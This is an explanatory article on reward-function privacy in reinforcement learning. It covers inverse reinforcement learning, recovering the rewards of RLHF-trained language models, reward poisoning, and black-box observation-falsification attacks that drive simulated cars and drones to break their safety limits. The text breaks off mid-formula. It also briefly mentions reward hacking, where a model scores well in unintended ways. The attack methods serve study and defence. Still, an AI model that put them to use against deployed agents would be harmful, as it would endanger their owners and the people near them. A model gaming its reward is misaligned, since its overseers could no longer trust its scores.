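# Protecting reward functions from adversarial inference in reinforcement learning

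## Rewards, policies and what an observer can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that a rule, called the reward function, assigns to each situation and action. The agent's owner designs this rule to reflect what they care about, such as which parts of a forest a patrol should guard or which machines on a network matter most. An agent that has learned its task well acts on those preferences, so anyone who watches it for long enough can try to infer them from its actions.

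Methods for working backwards from behaviour to rewards are called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) note in a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning that engineers mostly use these methods to obtain a reward function for a learning system, but that they can also serve as an attack on privacy. Protecting a reward function means getting the agent to do its job while giving an observer little evidence from which to infer its rewards. These aims are in tension, since a patrol that wandered at random would reveal nothing about its priorities but would also fail to guard any particular place.

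### A patrol with three sites

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

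Suppose a ranger patrol sets out every morning from the same station and visits one of three sites, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the park. The numbers come from a toy problem in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), which has three end states instead of sites. The patrol has a single state (the station at dawn) and three actions. Its reward function is the list 1, 2, 3. Its reward sequence is what it collects, perhaps 3, 3, 2, 3 over four days. The two are easy to confuse, and a defence may act on either.

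A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize its expected discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a patrol that always goes to site 3 has a return of $3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + \cdots = 30$, while one that always goes to site 1 has a return of 10. A Q-value is the expected discounted return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. If the patrol will go to site 3 every day from tomorrow, the Q-values of going to sites 1, 2 and 3 today are 28, 29 and 30.

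The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These frequencies add up to 1. For the patrol, which has only one state, they are the probabilities of the three sites. The sum of each frequency times its matching reward is the expected return scaled by $1-\gamma$. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses this identity throughout. Policies and occupancy measures also correspond one to one, so an observer who knows one can work out the other.

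Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability: $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$. It is zero for a patrol that always picks the same site and about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) for one that picks all three equally often. Many agents maximise a mixture of reward and entropy, partly because some randomness helps them explore. For a one-step choice like the patrol's, the best policy under that mixture is the softmax policy,

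$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\eta r(b)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the weight on reward. In problems where today's action changes tomorrow's state, a Q-value that also counts future entropy takes the place of $r$ in the exponent.

| Weight on reward, $\eta$ | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Mean daily reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.58 | 0.83 |
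| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 2.85 | 0.44 |
| very large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 0 |

The row for $\eta = 2$ matches, up to rounding, the policy that Chirra and colleagues give for their example (0.01, 0.12 and 0.87). It also shows how the policy leaks information about the rewards. The logarithm of the ratio of site 3's probability to site 2's is 2, which is $\eta$ times the gap between their rewards, because everything else cancels. The overall level of the rewards cannot be recovered from the probabilities, since adding 10 to every site's reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses the same formula to model a player who is only roughly rational, and there too the rewards can be recovered only up to a constant shift.

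In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a safety cost that its designer counts separately from reward. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states the task as maximising expected return while keeping the expected discounted cost under a threshold. Suppose each visit to site 3 carries a risk that costs 1, the other sites cost nothing, and the limit is an average of 0.5 a day. The best patrol then splits its days evenly between sites 3 and 2 and earns an average of 2.5 a day. To find this patrol, the agent maximises reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times the cost. Training raises the multiplier while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. Here the multiplier settles at 1, where site 3 (3 minus 1) and site 2 are both worth 2. The same method can enforce other limits, including a minimum on the reward itself.

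### Three kinds of observer

A poacher with binoculars sees states and actions: where the patrol is, and where it goes. That is already enough for inference. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper that turns the technique on network intruders, *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025)

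 defines IRL as inference from observed behaviour and, optionally, the agent's policy. Rewards do not appear on the list. The amount of watching matters a good deal, though. At the probabilities in the $\eta = 2$ row, there is an 85% chance that ten days of observation contain no visit to site 1 at all, which leaves the poacher unable to say how much less it is worth than the others. Chirra and colleagues test both ends of this range: an observer with as few as ten recorded runs, and one with the agent's true occupancy measure, which amounts to having watched forever.

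Other observers also see the rewards as they arrive. Against the patrol, this makes inference almost unnecessary, since one visit to each site reveals the whole reward function. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) describes how an eavesdropper might obtain rewards. A camera-equipped vehicle sends video over a wireless network to a server that runs the agent, the server sends actions back on another channel, and rewards may come from a third source. Encryption may protect only some of these channels, so the paper classifies eavesdroppers by whether they intercept states alone, states with actions, states with rewards, or all three. An eavesdropper with states and rewards can train a neural network to predict the discounted reward that will follow from a given state, then use that network to craft misleading inputs for the agent.

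Inkawhich and colleagues also assume that an adversary who cannot see rewards has no idea of the agent's goal, and that IRL would need every signal. That seems too strong, because where the patrol goes gives the poacher evidence about its purpose.

The best-placed observer holds the policy itself or the networks that estimate its Q-values. This is close to what security researchers call a "white-box" attacker, one who knows a model's parameters and structure. An observer who holds the policy doesn't have to estimate its probabilities from samples, and can read even the 0.016 for site 1 directly. Value networks can reveal more. If a patrol always goes to site 3, its policy shows only that site 3 is best. But its Q-values are 28, 29 and 30, and subtracting the 27 that it expects from tomorrow onwards gives the rewards, 1, 2 and 3. Such an observer may also have a benign purpose. *IR$^3$* (2026)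 reconstructs a reward function for a language model by comparing the trained model's responses with those of the version before training, in order to catch reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its designers did not intend.

The observer in an experiment can differ from the one that motivates the defence. Xu and colleagues motivate their defence with attackers who model the reward function from the agent's past rewards. The strongest attacker in their tests instead uses the agent's own estimates of reward and cost to choose its falsified observations. This attacker is in one sense harder to defend against, but the results cannot show how much an attacker would learn from the reward sequence alone.

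### Two harms

Disclosing a reward function can cause harm even if no one tampers with the agent. Poachers who work out what a patrol values can learn where the animals are. Chirra and colleagues give police patrols as another example, since the reward for each district may reflect crime rates or wealth. In their third example, an administrator keeps switching a network between configurations to stop intruders from gaining a lasting foothold. To set the rewards, the researchers run a simulated attacker against each configuration and assign a lower value the more machines the attacker takes over. Anyone who recovers that reward function has, in effect, a ranking of the network's weak points.

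The other harm occurs when an adversary uses the inferred reward function against the agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the example of a "cognitive" radar, which adapts its waveform and the time it spends on each target to maximise a utility function. This utility function serves as the radar's reward function. An adversary who estimates this function can predict how the radar will behave and jam the radar accordingly. The utility function needs protecting here only because knowing it makes the radar predictable.

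The harms require somewhat different knowledge. A poacher choosing where to hunt needs only the order of the sites. Someone who can send the patrol a limited number of false reports also benefits from knowing the gaps between the sites' rewards, since diverting the patrol from site 3 to site 1 reduces the park's reward by 2, while diverting it to site 2 reduces it by only 1. A defence that obscures the gaps could still reveal the order.

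Bergerault and colleagues reverse the roles in the ranger example, so that the patrol infers the poacher's reward in order to plan against the poacher. They find that watching passively is sometimes not enough. If a poacher never goes near site 3, perhaps there is nothing there worth taking, or perhaps the patrol is always there. As long as the patrol keeps to one schedule, both explanations fit equally well, but the patrol's best schedule would be very different under each. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no method can guarantee a nearly best plan from observations of one fixed pair of policies, even with unlimited data. Their remedy is for the patrol to vary its schedule and see how the poacher responds. The result is somewhat reassuring for an agent whose observers can only watch, but less so for Krishnamurthy's radar, whose adversary flies a drone in deliberate manoeuvres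 and records the radar's response to each.

### Reward poisoning is a different attack

In reward inference the adversary learns the rewards, whereas in reward poisoning it changes them. Lei and colleagues classify poisoning as a threat to the reward function's security and inference as a threat to its privacy. This distinction is useful because in inference the agent knows the true rewards and the adversary does not, while in poisoning the adversary often knows them and the agent does not.

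In the precise version given by Banihashem and colleagues, the attacker knows the whole decision process, including the true reward function, and wants the agent to adopt a target policy. The attacker looks for the reward function closest to the true one (in Euclidean distance) under which the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by a set margin. Suppose the attacker wants the patrol at site 1 every day and sets the margin at 0.1. The attacker would then replace the three sites' rewards of 1, 2 and 3 with roughly 2.07, 1.97 and 1.97. A patrol trained on those numbers goes to site 1 and earns the park a true reward of 1 a day instead of 3.

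Other versions relax the goal or the timing. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attacker sees the true reward, while the agent sees a corrupted one on some fraction of steps. The attacker tries to lower the agent's return without targeting a particular policy. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that bias the reward signal, and so the direction of learning, without changing how the environment behaves. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists reward poisoning alongside attacks that alter the agent's actions before they take effect or tamper with the environment's state transitions.

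A poisoner who lacked the full knowledge that Banihashem and colleagues assume might have to infer the true rewards before poisoning them. In the defence they propose, the agent does the inferring. It assumes the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible, works out which true reward functions could have led to the poisoned one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across all of them.

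## How an observer infers a reward function

Suppose the poacher has watched the patrol for a season and recorded the date and site of each visit. To infer a reward function from these records, the poacher must assume something about how the patrol chooses sites, since it could go to site 3 every day because the site is valuable or merely out of habit. IRL methods differ mainly in this assumption. The earliest ones assume that the agent never makes a mistake.

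### Rewards that make the policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and how the environment responds to each action. The observer looks for a list $R$ of rewards, one for each state, under which that policy is optimal. Let $P^*$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes some other action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every $a$,

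$$(P^* - P_a)(I - \gamma P^*)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

In *Lecture 12*, course notes from the Swiss university EPFL, Cevher (2020) derives this condition from the definition of a Q-value. The product $(I-\gamma P^*)^{-1}R$ is the list of state values, the discounted return from each state onwards. Multiplying it by $P^*-P_a$ gives the average value of the next state under the policy's action minus the average under $a$. So the condition is that no single change of action would lead to a next state with a higher average value.

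The inequalities are linear in $R$, which makes them easy to solve, but they rule out very little. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because every policy is optimal when nothing is worth anything. More watching doesn't cure this, since, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note, even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour fails to single out one reward function. Ng and Russell therefore add a rule for choosing among the candidates, and the result is a linear programme:

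$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi^*(s)} \big[Q(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q(s,a)\big] \; - \; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of each reward. The bracket is the margin by which the agent's action beats the next best one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the reasoning behind the two terms: a wide margin picks out rewards that clearly separate the agent's policy from its rivals, while the penalty $\lambda$ pushes most rewards to zero and keeps the answer simple.

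In one example, a patrol always goes to site 3, and rewards are limited to between −3 and 3. The patrol's choice today doesn't affect tomorrow, so the margin is site 3's reward minus the better of the other two. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the programme returns rewards of −3, −3 and 3 for the three sites. Between 0.5 and 1 it returns 0, 0 and 3, and above 1 it returns zeros. The patrol's behaviour is the same in each case, so which answer the programme returns depends on the observer's choice of $\lambda$. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, but all three answers give sites 1 and 2 equal rewards.

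An observer who has recorded runs but not the full policy can write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from a road or density of tracks. In each round, the observer finds weights under which the recorded runs outscore every policy on a list by as much as possible, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the list. Cevher bounds the number of rounds for a version that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. With $k$ features, matching the agent's performance to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a large environment alone is not much protection if the observer can guess which features the reward depends on.

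The assumption that the agent always chooses perfectly is a bigger problem. The softmax patrol with $\eta = 2$ visits all three sites, though it visits some rarely. An agent that never errs would mix the sites only if they were worth the same, so under this assumption only three equal rewards fit all of the patrol's choices exactly.

### Allowing for mistakes

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE-IRL), which Brian Ziebart introduced and which had become the most popular approach by then. MCE-IRL models the agent as maximising reward plus entropy, which makes it the softmax agent. A rare visit to site 1 therefore counts as a random slip and no longer contradicts the model.

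The derivation starts without a reward function. The observer considers all policies whose discounted feature totals match those in the demonstrations and picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the discounted sum of the policy's entropy at each step. ("Causal" means that each step counts only what the agent could know by then. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include the environment's randomness, so the modelled agent would favour actions with uncertain outcomes.) Each matching condition is a constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier, like the one that enforced the patrol's safety limit. These multipliers are the weights of a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour.

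If there is one feature for each pair of state and action, matching the features means matching the occupancy measure. Chirra and colleagues write the problem in that form, with $\tilde\rho$ for the observed occupancy measure:

$$\max_r \min_\rho \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r] - \mathcal{H}(\rho).$$

The inner minimisation finds the policy that does best under the candidate rewards, counting entropy as a bonus. The outer maximisation then updates the rewards using the gradient $\tilde\rho(s,a)-\rho(s,a)$ for each state and action, so the estimated reward rises where the real agent takes that action in that state more often than the modelled one, and falls where it does so less often. The updates stop when the two occupancy measures agree. Cevher's notes derive the same update by maximising the likelihood of the observed actions.

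Here is that procedure on the patrol with $\eta=2$, starting from zero rewards and taking steps of size 1:

| Updates | Estimated rewards (sites 1, 2, 3) | Modelled frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | −0.32, −0.22, 0.53 | 0.225, 0.249, 0.526 |
| 10 | −1.14, −0.47, 1.61 | 0.054, 0.105, 0.840 |
| In the limit | −2, 0, 2 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 |

The final estimate is the true reward function doubled, with 4 subtracted from each entry. The rewards are doubled because the observer can't tell $\eta$ apart from the size of the rewards, and they can be shifted by 4 because a constant added to every entry cancels out of every softmax policy. In both the estimate and the true reward function, site 3's reward is as far above site 2's as site 2's is above site 1's.

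For a one-step choice like this, the observer can skip the updates and take the logarithms of the three frequencies, getting about −4.14, −2.14 and −0.14. An observer who knew $\eta$ could halve these values to recover the rewards up to an additive constant.

Those frequencies are exact, but an observer has only counts from a limited number of days. In a thousand days the patrol makes about 16 visits to site 1, 117 to site 2 and 867 to site 3. The standard error on the logarithm of the ratio between sites 1 and 2 is about 0.27, so the estimated gap is 2, give or take 13%. After ten days the most likely record has no visits to site 1, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so is that site's estimated reward. In practice an observer would add a penalty on rewards of large magnitude, so the estimate again depends partly on the observer's choices.

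When today's action changes tomorrow's state, logarithms return differences in Q-values instead of rewards. Consider a patrol that sets off north because the richest site is two days' walk away. North gets a high probability, although the first day's walk earns nothing. To find the reward for an action, the observer subtracts the value of what comes next:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

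where $V$ also counts future entropy. A 2021 method called IQ-Learn is built around this identity. MCE-IRL has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward function, while IQ-Learn fits a single Q-function to the demonstrations and gets both the policy and the rewards from it.

Chirra and colleagues chose IQ-Learn because it performs well with few demonstrations. They gave it ten recorded runs in each of three settings: network defence, a grid puzzle called Frozen Lake, and randomly generated decision processes. To judge a recovered reward function, they computed the best policy for it and scored that policy with the true rewards. It scored almost as high as the true optimal policy, even though the observed agents had deliberately randomised their actions to hide their rewards. A poacher would learn much less from watching the patrol for ten days, but each run in these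 settings contains many decisions, and a run that heads for a goal gives evidence about every state it passes through.

Most of these methods return a table of numbers or a neural network, which an observer may find hard to interpret. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and improved them by evolutionary search until the functions explained an expert's trajectories. They report accurate rewards on simulated robots, grid worlds with written instructions and tasks in Android phone apps. For an owner who wants to keep a reward function private, code is probably a greater risk than a table, because any programmer can read the preferences in it.

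### When the observer has the rewards

An eavesdropper who logs rewards together with states and actions has an easier job and doesn't need IRL. The log is a list of examples, and the observer fits a function $f$ that predicts the reward from the state and action:

$$\min_f \sum_t \big(r_t - f(s_t,a_t)\big)^2.$$

This is ordinary regression. With a handful of states and actions, the best fit is the average of the rewards logged for each state-action pair. With camera images as states, $f$ would be a neural network, and its predictions would be reliable only for situations similar to those in the log.

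The fitted rewards are in the owner's units, with no unknown scale or constant, whereas the poacher with the notebook needed a thousand days to estimate one gap roughly. Regression still works when the logged rewards are noisy, but it needs more data. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 readings is typically off by about 0.1.

Regression also requires no assumption about why the agent acts as it does, so a badly trained or deliberately erratic agent reveals as much per visit as an expert. Erratic behaviour can even help the observer. A patrol that picks sites uniformly at random has less than a 2% chance of missing site 1 for ten days, compared with 85% for the $\eta=2$ patrol. A defence that randomises actions could therefore reveal more to an observer who sees rewards.

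Regression can't estimate the value of a site that never appears in the log. But if the patrol seems competent and never goes to site 1, the observer can infer from this behaviour that site 1 is probably worth less than the others. Conversely, an observer who intercepts the reward sequence 3, 3, 2, 3 but no states or actions learns that some site is worth 3 and another is worth 2, but not which sites they are.

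### Recovering the rewards of language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They build a reward model that scores responses the way people would, then train the language model to write responses that score well. In principle IRL applies, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Several groups have tried using it to audit the objectives a model has learned, and a competitor could use the same methods to infer them.

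Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used RLHF to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they paired a response from the trained model with one from the original, pre-RLHF model. They then fitted a linear score on the original model's internal representations to rank the trained model's response higher. The fit gave double weight to pairs ranked the wrong way round. The recovered scores classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

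Those figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the reward function. The recovered reward matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did, so the two can't be the same function. Different stages of the fit also produced reward functions that classified about equally well but scored the same kinds of sentence quite differently. Still, someone who wants to copy the effect of a developer's training may not need the exact reward. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on the recovered reward, its rate of toxic responses on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% using the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards lowered the rate only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%.

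Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, represent the ambiguity using a form of Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one estimate. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments. Bou and colleagues make it manageable by freezing the language model and inferring only the weights $\theta$ of a linear score. The probability that the trained model's response beats the original's is a logistic function of $\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. They split the data into five batches and use the distribution from each batch as the starting point for the next.

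When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward inferred after one batch of data, it learned to avoid toxic words by rambling, repeating itself and breaking off mid-sentence. From the second batch onwards, training on the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one. The distribution over rewards also narrowed with each batch, but a narrow distribution can still have the wrong centre, and in one comparison a much narrower distribution was only about as accurate. The method separated toxic from non-toxic text better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than on a 1-billion-parameter one. Model size made little difference for helpfulness, which is harder to detect from word choice. The recovered reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly for the smaller model and 72.9% for the larger. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports better results on toxicity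 from concentrating on the pairs that a recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, because those pairs reveal the most about what it is still missing.

An outsider may not have responses from the model as it was before RLHF, which Joselowitz and colleagues and Bou and colleagues both used, because customers of a closed model see only the finished product. When Joselowitz and colleagues removed the contrasting toxic examples from a toy version of the toxicity experiment, which used one-line sentences, precision was 64%, compared with a peak of 74% when they were included. The contrasting examples therefore seem helpful but not essential, at least for a property this simple. If a developer publishes the model's weights from before and after RLHF, an observer has everything the experiments used.

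### Attacks without the reward function

Keeping the reward function secret hides what it would reveal about the owner, but an adversary who only wants the agent to fail may not need to know it.

Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an attacker for board games that never sees the victim's rewards. The attacker tries to make the victim's behaviour unpredictable, on the theory that a player close to winning usually has only a few good moves, so an unpredictable player is probably not close to winning. The attacker first varies its play as much as it can to see many positions. It then records 100,000 of its own moves with their outcomes and a million of the victim's moves, and estimates the entropy of the victim's choices in each position. It then trains on those records, with the victim's entropy as its reward.

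In the game Breakthrough, this attacker won nearly every match, while an attacker trained on the same kind of data with actual wins and losses as its reward won about 40%. In Havannah, however, the first attacker did no better than one trained on random rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues could not clearly explain the success in Breakthrough, but they suspect that entropy gave a useful signal where wins were rare (fewer than 1% of the recorded games). The victims had also learned by playing against random opponents, which can leave large weaknesses in a strategy. The result shows that this kind of attack can work, but it might have been much harder against a stronger victim.

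That attacker had to play against its victim. Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to avoid this and introduced an algorithm that estimates a victim's Q-function from recordings alone. Casper called the findings preliminary.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since given a much fuller demonstration in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They attack controllers that operate simulated cars and drones while keeping a safety cost under a limit. The attacker can't see inside the controller or test inputs on it, but has 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying and can slightly falsify the sensor readings once the controller is running.

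The attacker uses the recordings to train a dynamics model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. It also trains a learner in a copy of the environment, along with a constraint model that distinguishes states in the recordings from states the learner visits. The constraint model gives high scores to states typical of the learner, on the assumption that what a safe expert avoids is likely to be unsafe. The learner trains to collect the task's reward while avoiding high scores, and then the constraint model updates. After two such rounds, the learner becomes the surrogate, a stand-in for the unknown controller. During the attack, the attacker searches at every time step for a small change to the observation that would lead the surrogate to take an action whose predicted outcome scores high. It makes 25 small adjustments to the observation and passes the result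 to the real controller.

At the largest falsifications in the main comparison, the average safety cost of an episode rose as follows:

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive (road driving) | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Episodes in the car and drone tasks last at most 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, so in two of the tasks the controller was breaking its safety rules most of the time. These violations were hard to detect from the reward. On MetaDrive, the return was between 247 and 256 under attack and 256.5 without it. Fan and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and falsification size, and the attack did more damage than random falsification in 12 of them. In seven, it also beat both of the attacks that used the victim's own estimates of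 future reward or cost, so a lack of inside knowledge of the reward evidently did not limit the attacker in those cases.

In another experiment, a small wheeled robot under the attack left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random falsification of the same size and in all 20 runs with no attack.

Keeping the victim's own recordings secret might not help much. When the attacker used recordings of a different controller for the same task, the damage was typically about the same (median ratio 1.03). Fan and colleagues corrupted the recordings before release by adding noise to the observations or actions, or by mixing in episodes of random behaviour. The results were erratic. On DroneRun, this cut the damage to a sixth or multiplied it by 25, depending on the corruption and the attack size.

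However, the attacker still needs to know the task's reward or have a reasonable substitute, because the surrogate learns from that reward in the attacker's copy of the environment. Almost anyone could write a reward function for a car that should drive fast around a circle. The ranger patrol would be a harder target because the park keeps its task reward private, so a poacher would first have to run IRL on the notebook.

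## When a reward function counts as hidden

The linear programme gave the poacher three different reward estimates for the same patrol, and MCE-IRL gave a fourth. None of them matched the true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. But a poacher who believes the sites are worth −2, 0 and 2 still knows which is best, which is worst, and that the third is halfway between them. Keeping an observer from the exact rewards is therefore not enough to protect the patrol, and a definition of "hidden" has to distinguish the errors that matter to an observer from those that don't.

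### Different numbers, same behaviour

Two harmless changes have already come up. One is positive scaling, $r' = c\,r$ with $c > 0$. If the sites were worth 10, 20 and 30, every policy would earn ten times as much and the best would still be the best. The other is an added constant, $r' = r + c$. If the sites were worth 11, 12 and 13, every policy's discounted return would rise by $10/(1-0.9) = 100$. (This assumes that the patrols go on forever. If a run can end early, an extra 10 per step is a reason to prolong it.)

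A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, for which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Each step adds an amount for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts the same amount for leaving it. Over a whole run, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

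Suppose the patrol can also sleep at a camp to the north, from which it can reach a far site. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and give the camp a potential of 10 and the station a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station to near site and back | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Station to camp | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Camp to far site, then station | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Camp straight back to station | 0 | −10 | −10 |

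Under either set of rewards, a trip to the far site has a discounted value of 9 (0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9 + 0.9 × 0), and walking to the camp and turning back has a value of 0. A poacher who read the last column one row at a time would wrongly conclude that the animals live at the camp and that the far site is empty, but could still use the column to compare any two whole trips correctly.

Gleave (2022) points out in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* that adding a constant $c$ to the reward is a case of shaping in which every state has the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. If $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that potential is −100.

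Random outcomes allow one more kind of change to the reward function. If the patrol finds tracks at a site half the time, a reward of 4 for tracks and 0 for none is equivalent to a reward of 2 either way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It covers any change that preserves the average reward of each action, so a move that can never happen can have any reward.

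### Two levels of recovery

The amount of this ambiguity an observer faces depends on what they know. The table describes observers with unlimited data and draws mostly on the results of Skalse and colleagues. Redistribution remains possible in every row.

| What the observer knows exactly | What else could differ in the reward function |
|---|---|
| The Q-values | Nothing |
| A softmax policy and its $\eta$ | Potential-based shaping |
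| A softmax policy but not $\eta$ | Shaping and positive scaling |
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |

The last two rows correspond to two standards of recovery. Under the weaker one, the recovered reward function $\tilde r$ has the same optimal policies as the true one, $r$. Under the stronger one, the two functions give the same ordering of all policies, so whichever of two policies earns more under $r$ also earns more under $\tilde r$. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two reward functions give the same ordering exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other.

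Two reward functions that rank policies in the same order have the same optimal policies, because the optimal policies are the ones ranked highest. Reward functions with the same optimal policies can still rank the other policies differently. An estimate of 2, 1 and 3 for the original three sites correctly makes site 3 the best place to patrol, but it wrongly ranks site 1 above site 2. That error might not show until site 3 floods, when a poacher relying on the estimate would expect the patrol at site 1 and meet it at site 2.

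"All policies" includes random ones, so the ordering contains more than a ranking of sites. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, an estimate of 1, 2.9 and 3 ranks the sites correctly but misorders some policies. A patrol that spends 40% of its days at site 1 and 60% at site 3 earns 2.2 a day, more than the 2 it would earn by always going to site 2, but under the estimate it would earn less. To order every such mixture correctly, an estimate must have the gaps between rewards in the right proportion. An observer who has the ordering therefore knows that diverting the patrol from site 3 to site 1 does twice the damage of diverting it to site 2. The observer lacks only the unit and the zero point of the rewards, and neither affects any choice between policies.

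Chirra and colleagues judge defences by these two levels and prove that a patrol can randomise its actions and still reveal the whole ordering.

All this assumes the observer has the right model of the agent. Skalse and Abate also show which wrong assumptions are harmless. An observer who uses the maximum causal entropy model with the wrong $\eta$ still gets the ordering, but any other mistake about how the agent chooses removes that guarantee. If the observer's model assumes perfect choices, no mistake is harmless. The most robust of the three standard models applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values, without counting future entropy. An observer who uses it recovers the optimal policies of any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

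Nearly every method also needs the correct discount factor. An observer who thinks $\gamma$ is 0.5 would have to value the far site at 18, not 10, to give the trip its discounted value of 9. Keeping $\gamma$ private would probably give an owner little protection, since these results concern exact recovery and Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong $\gamma$ to give a roughly right answer.

### Measuring partial recovery

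Exact matches are rare in experiments, so researchers use graded measures. Even after a thousand days, the poacher's estimate of one gap was uncertain by 13%, which is enough to put some pairs of similar policies in the wrong order.

The simplest measure of how close a recovered reward function is to the true one is entrywise distance, such as the largest difference between matching entries. Pearson correlation measures how closely the entries rise and fall together, ignoring scale and added constants. A third approach trains a policy on the recovered reward function and measures how much true reward the policy earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020).

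Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) as an alternative that needs no training. It first puts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

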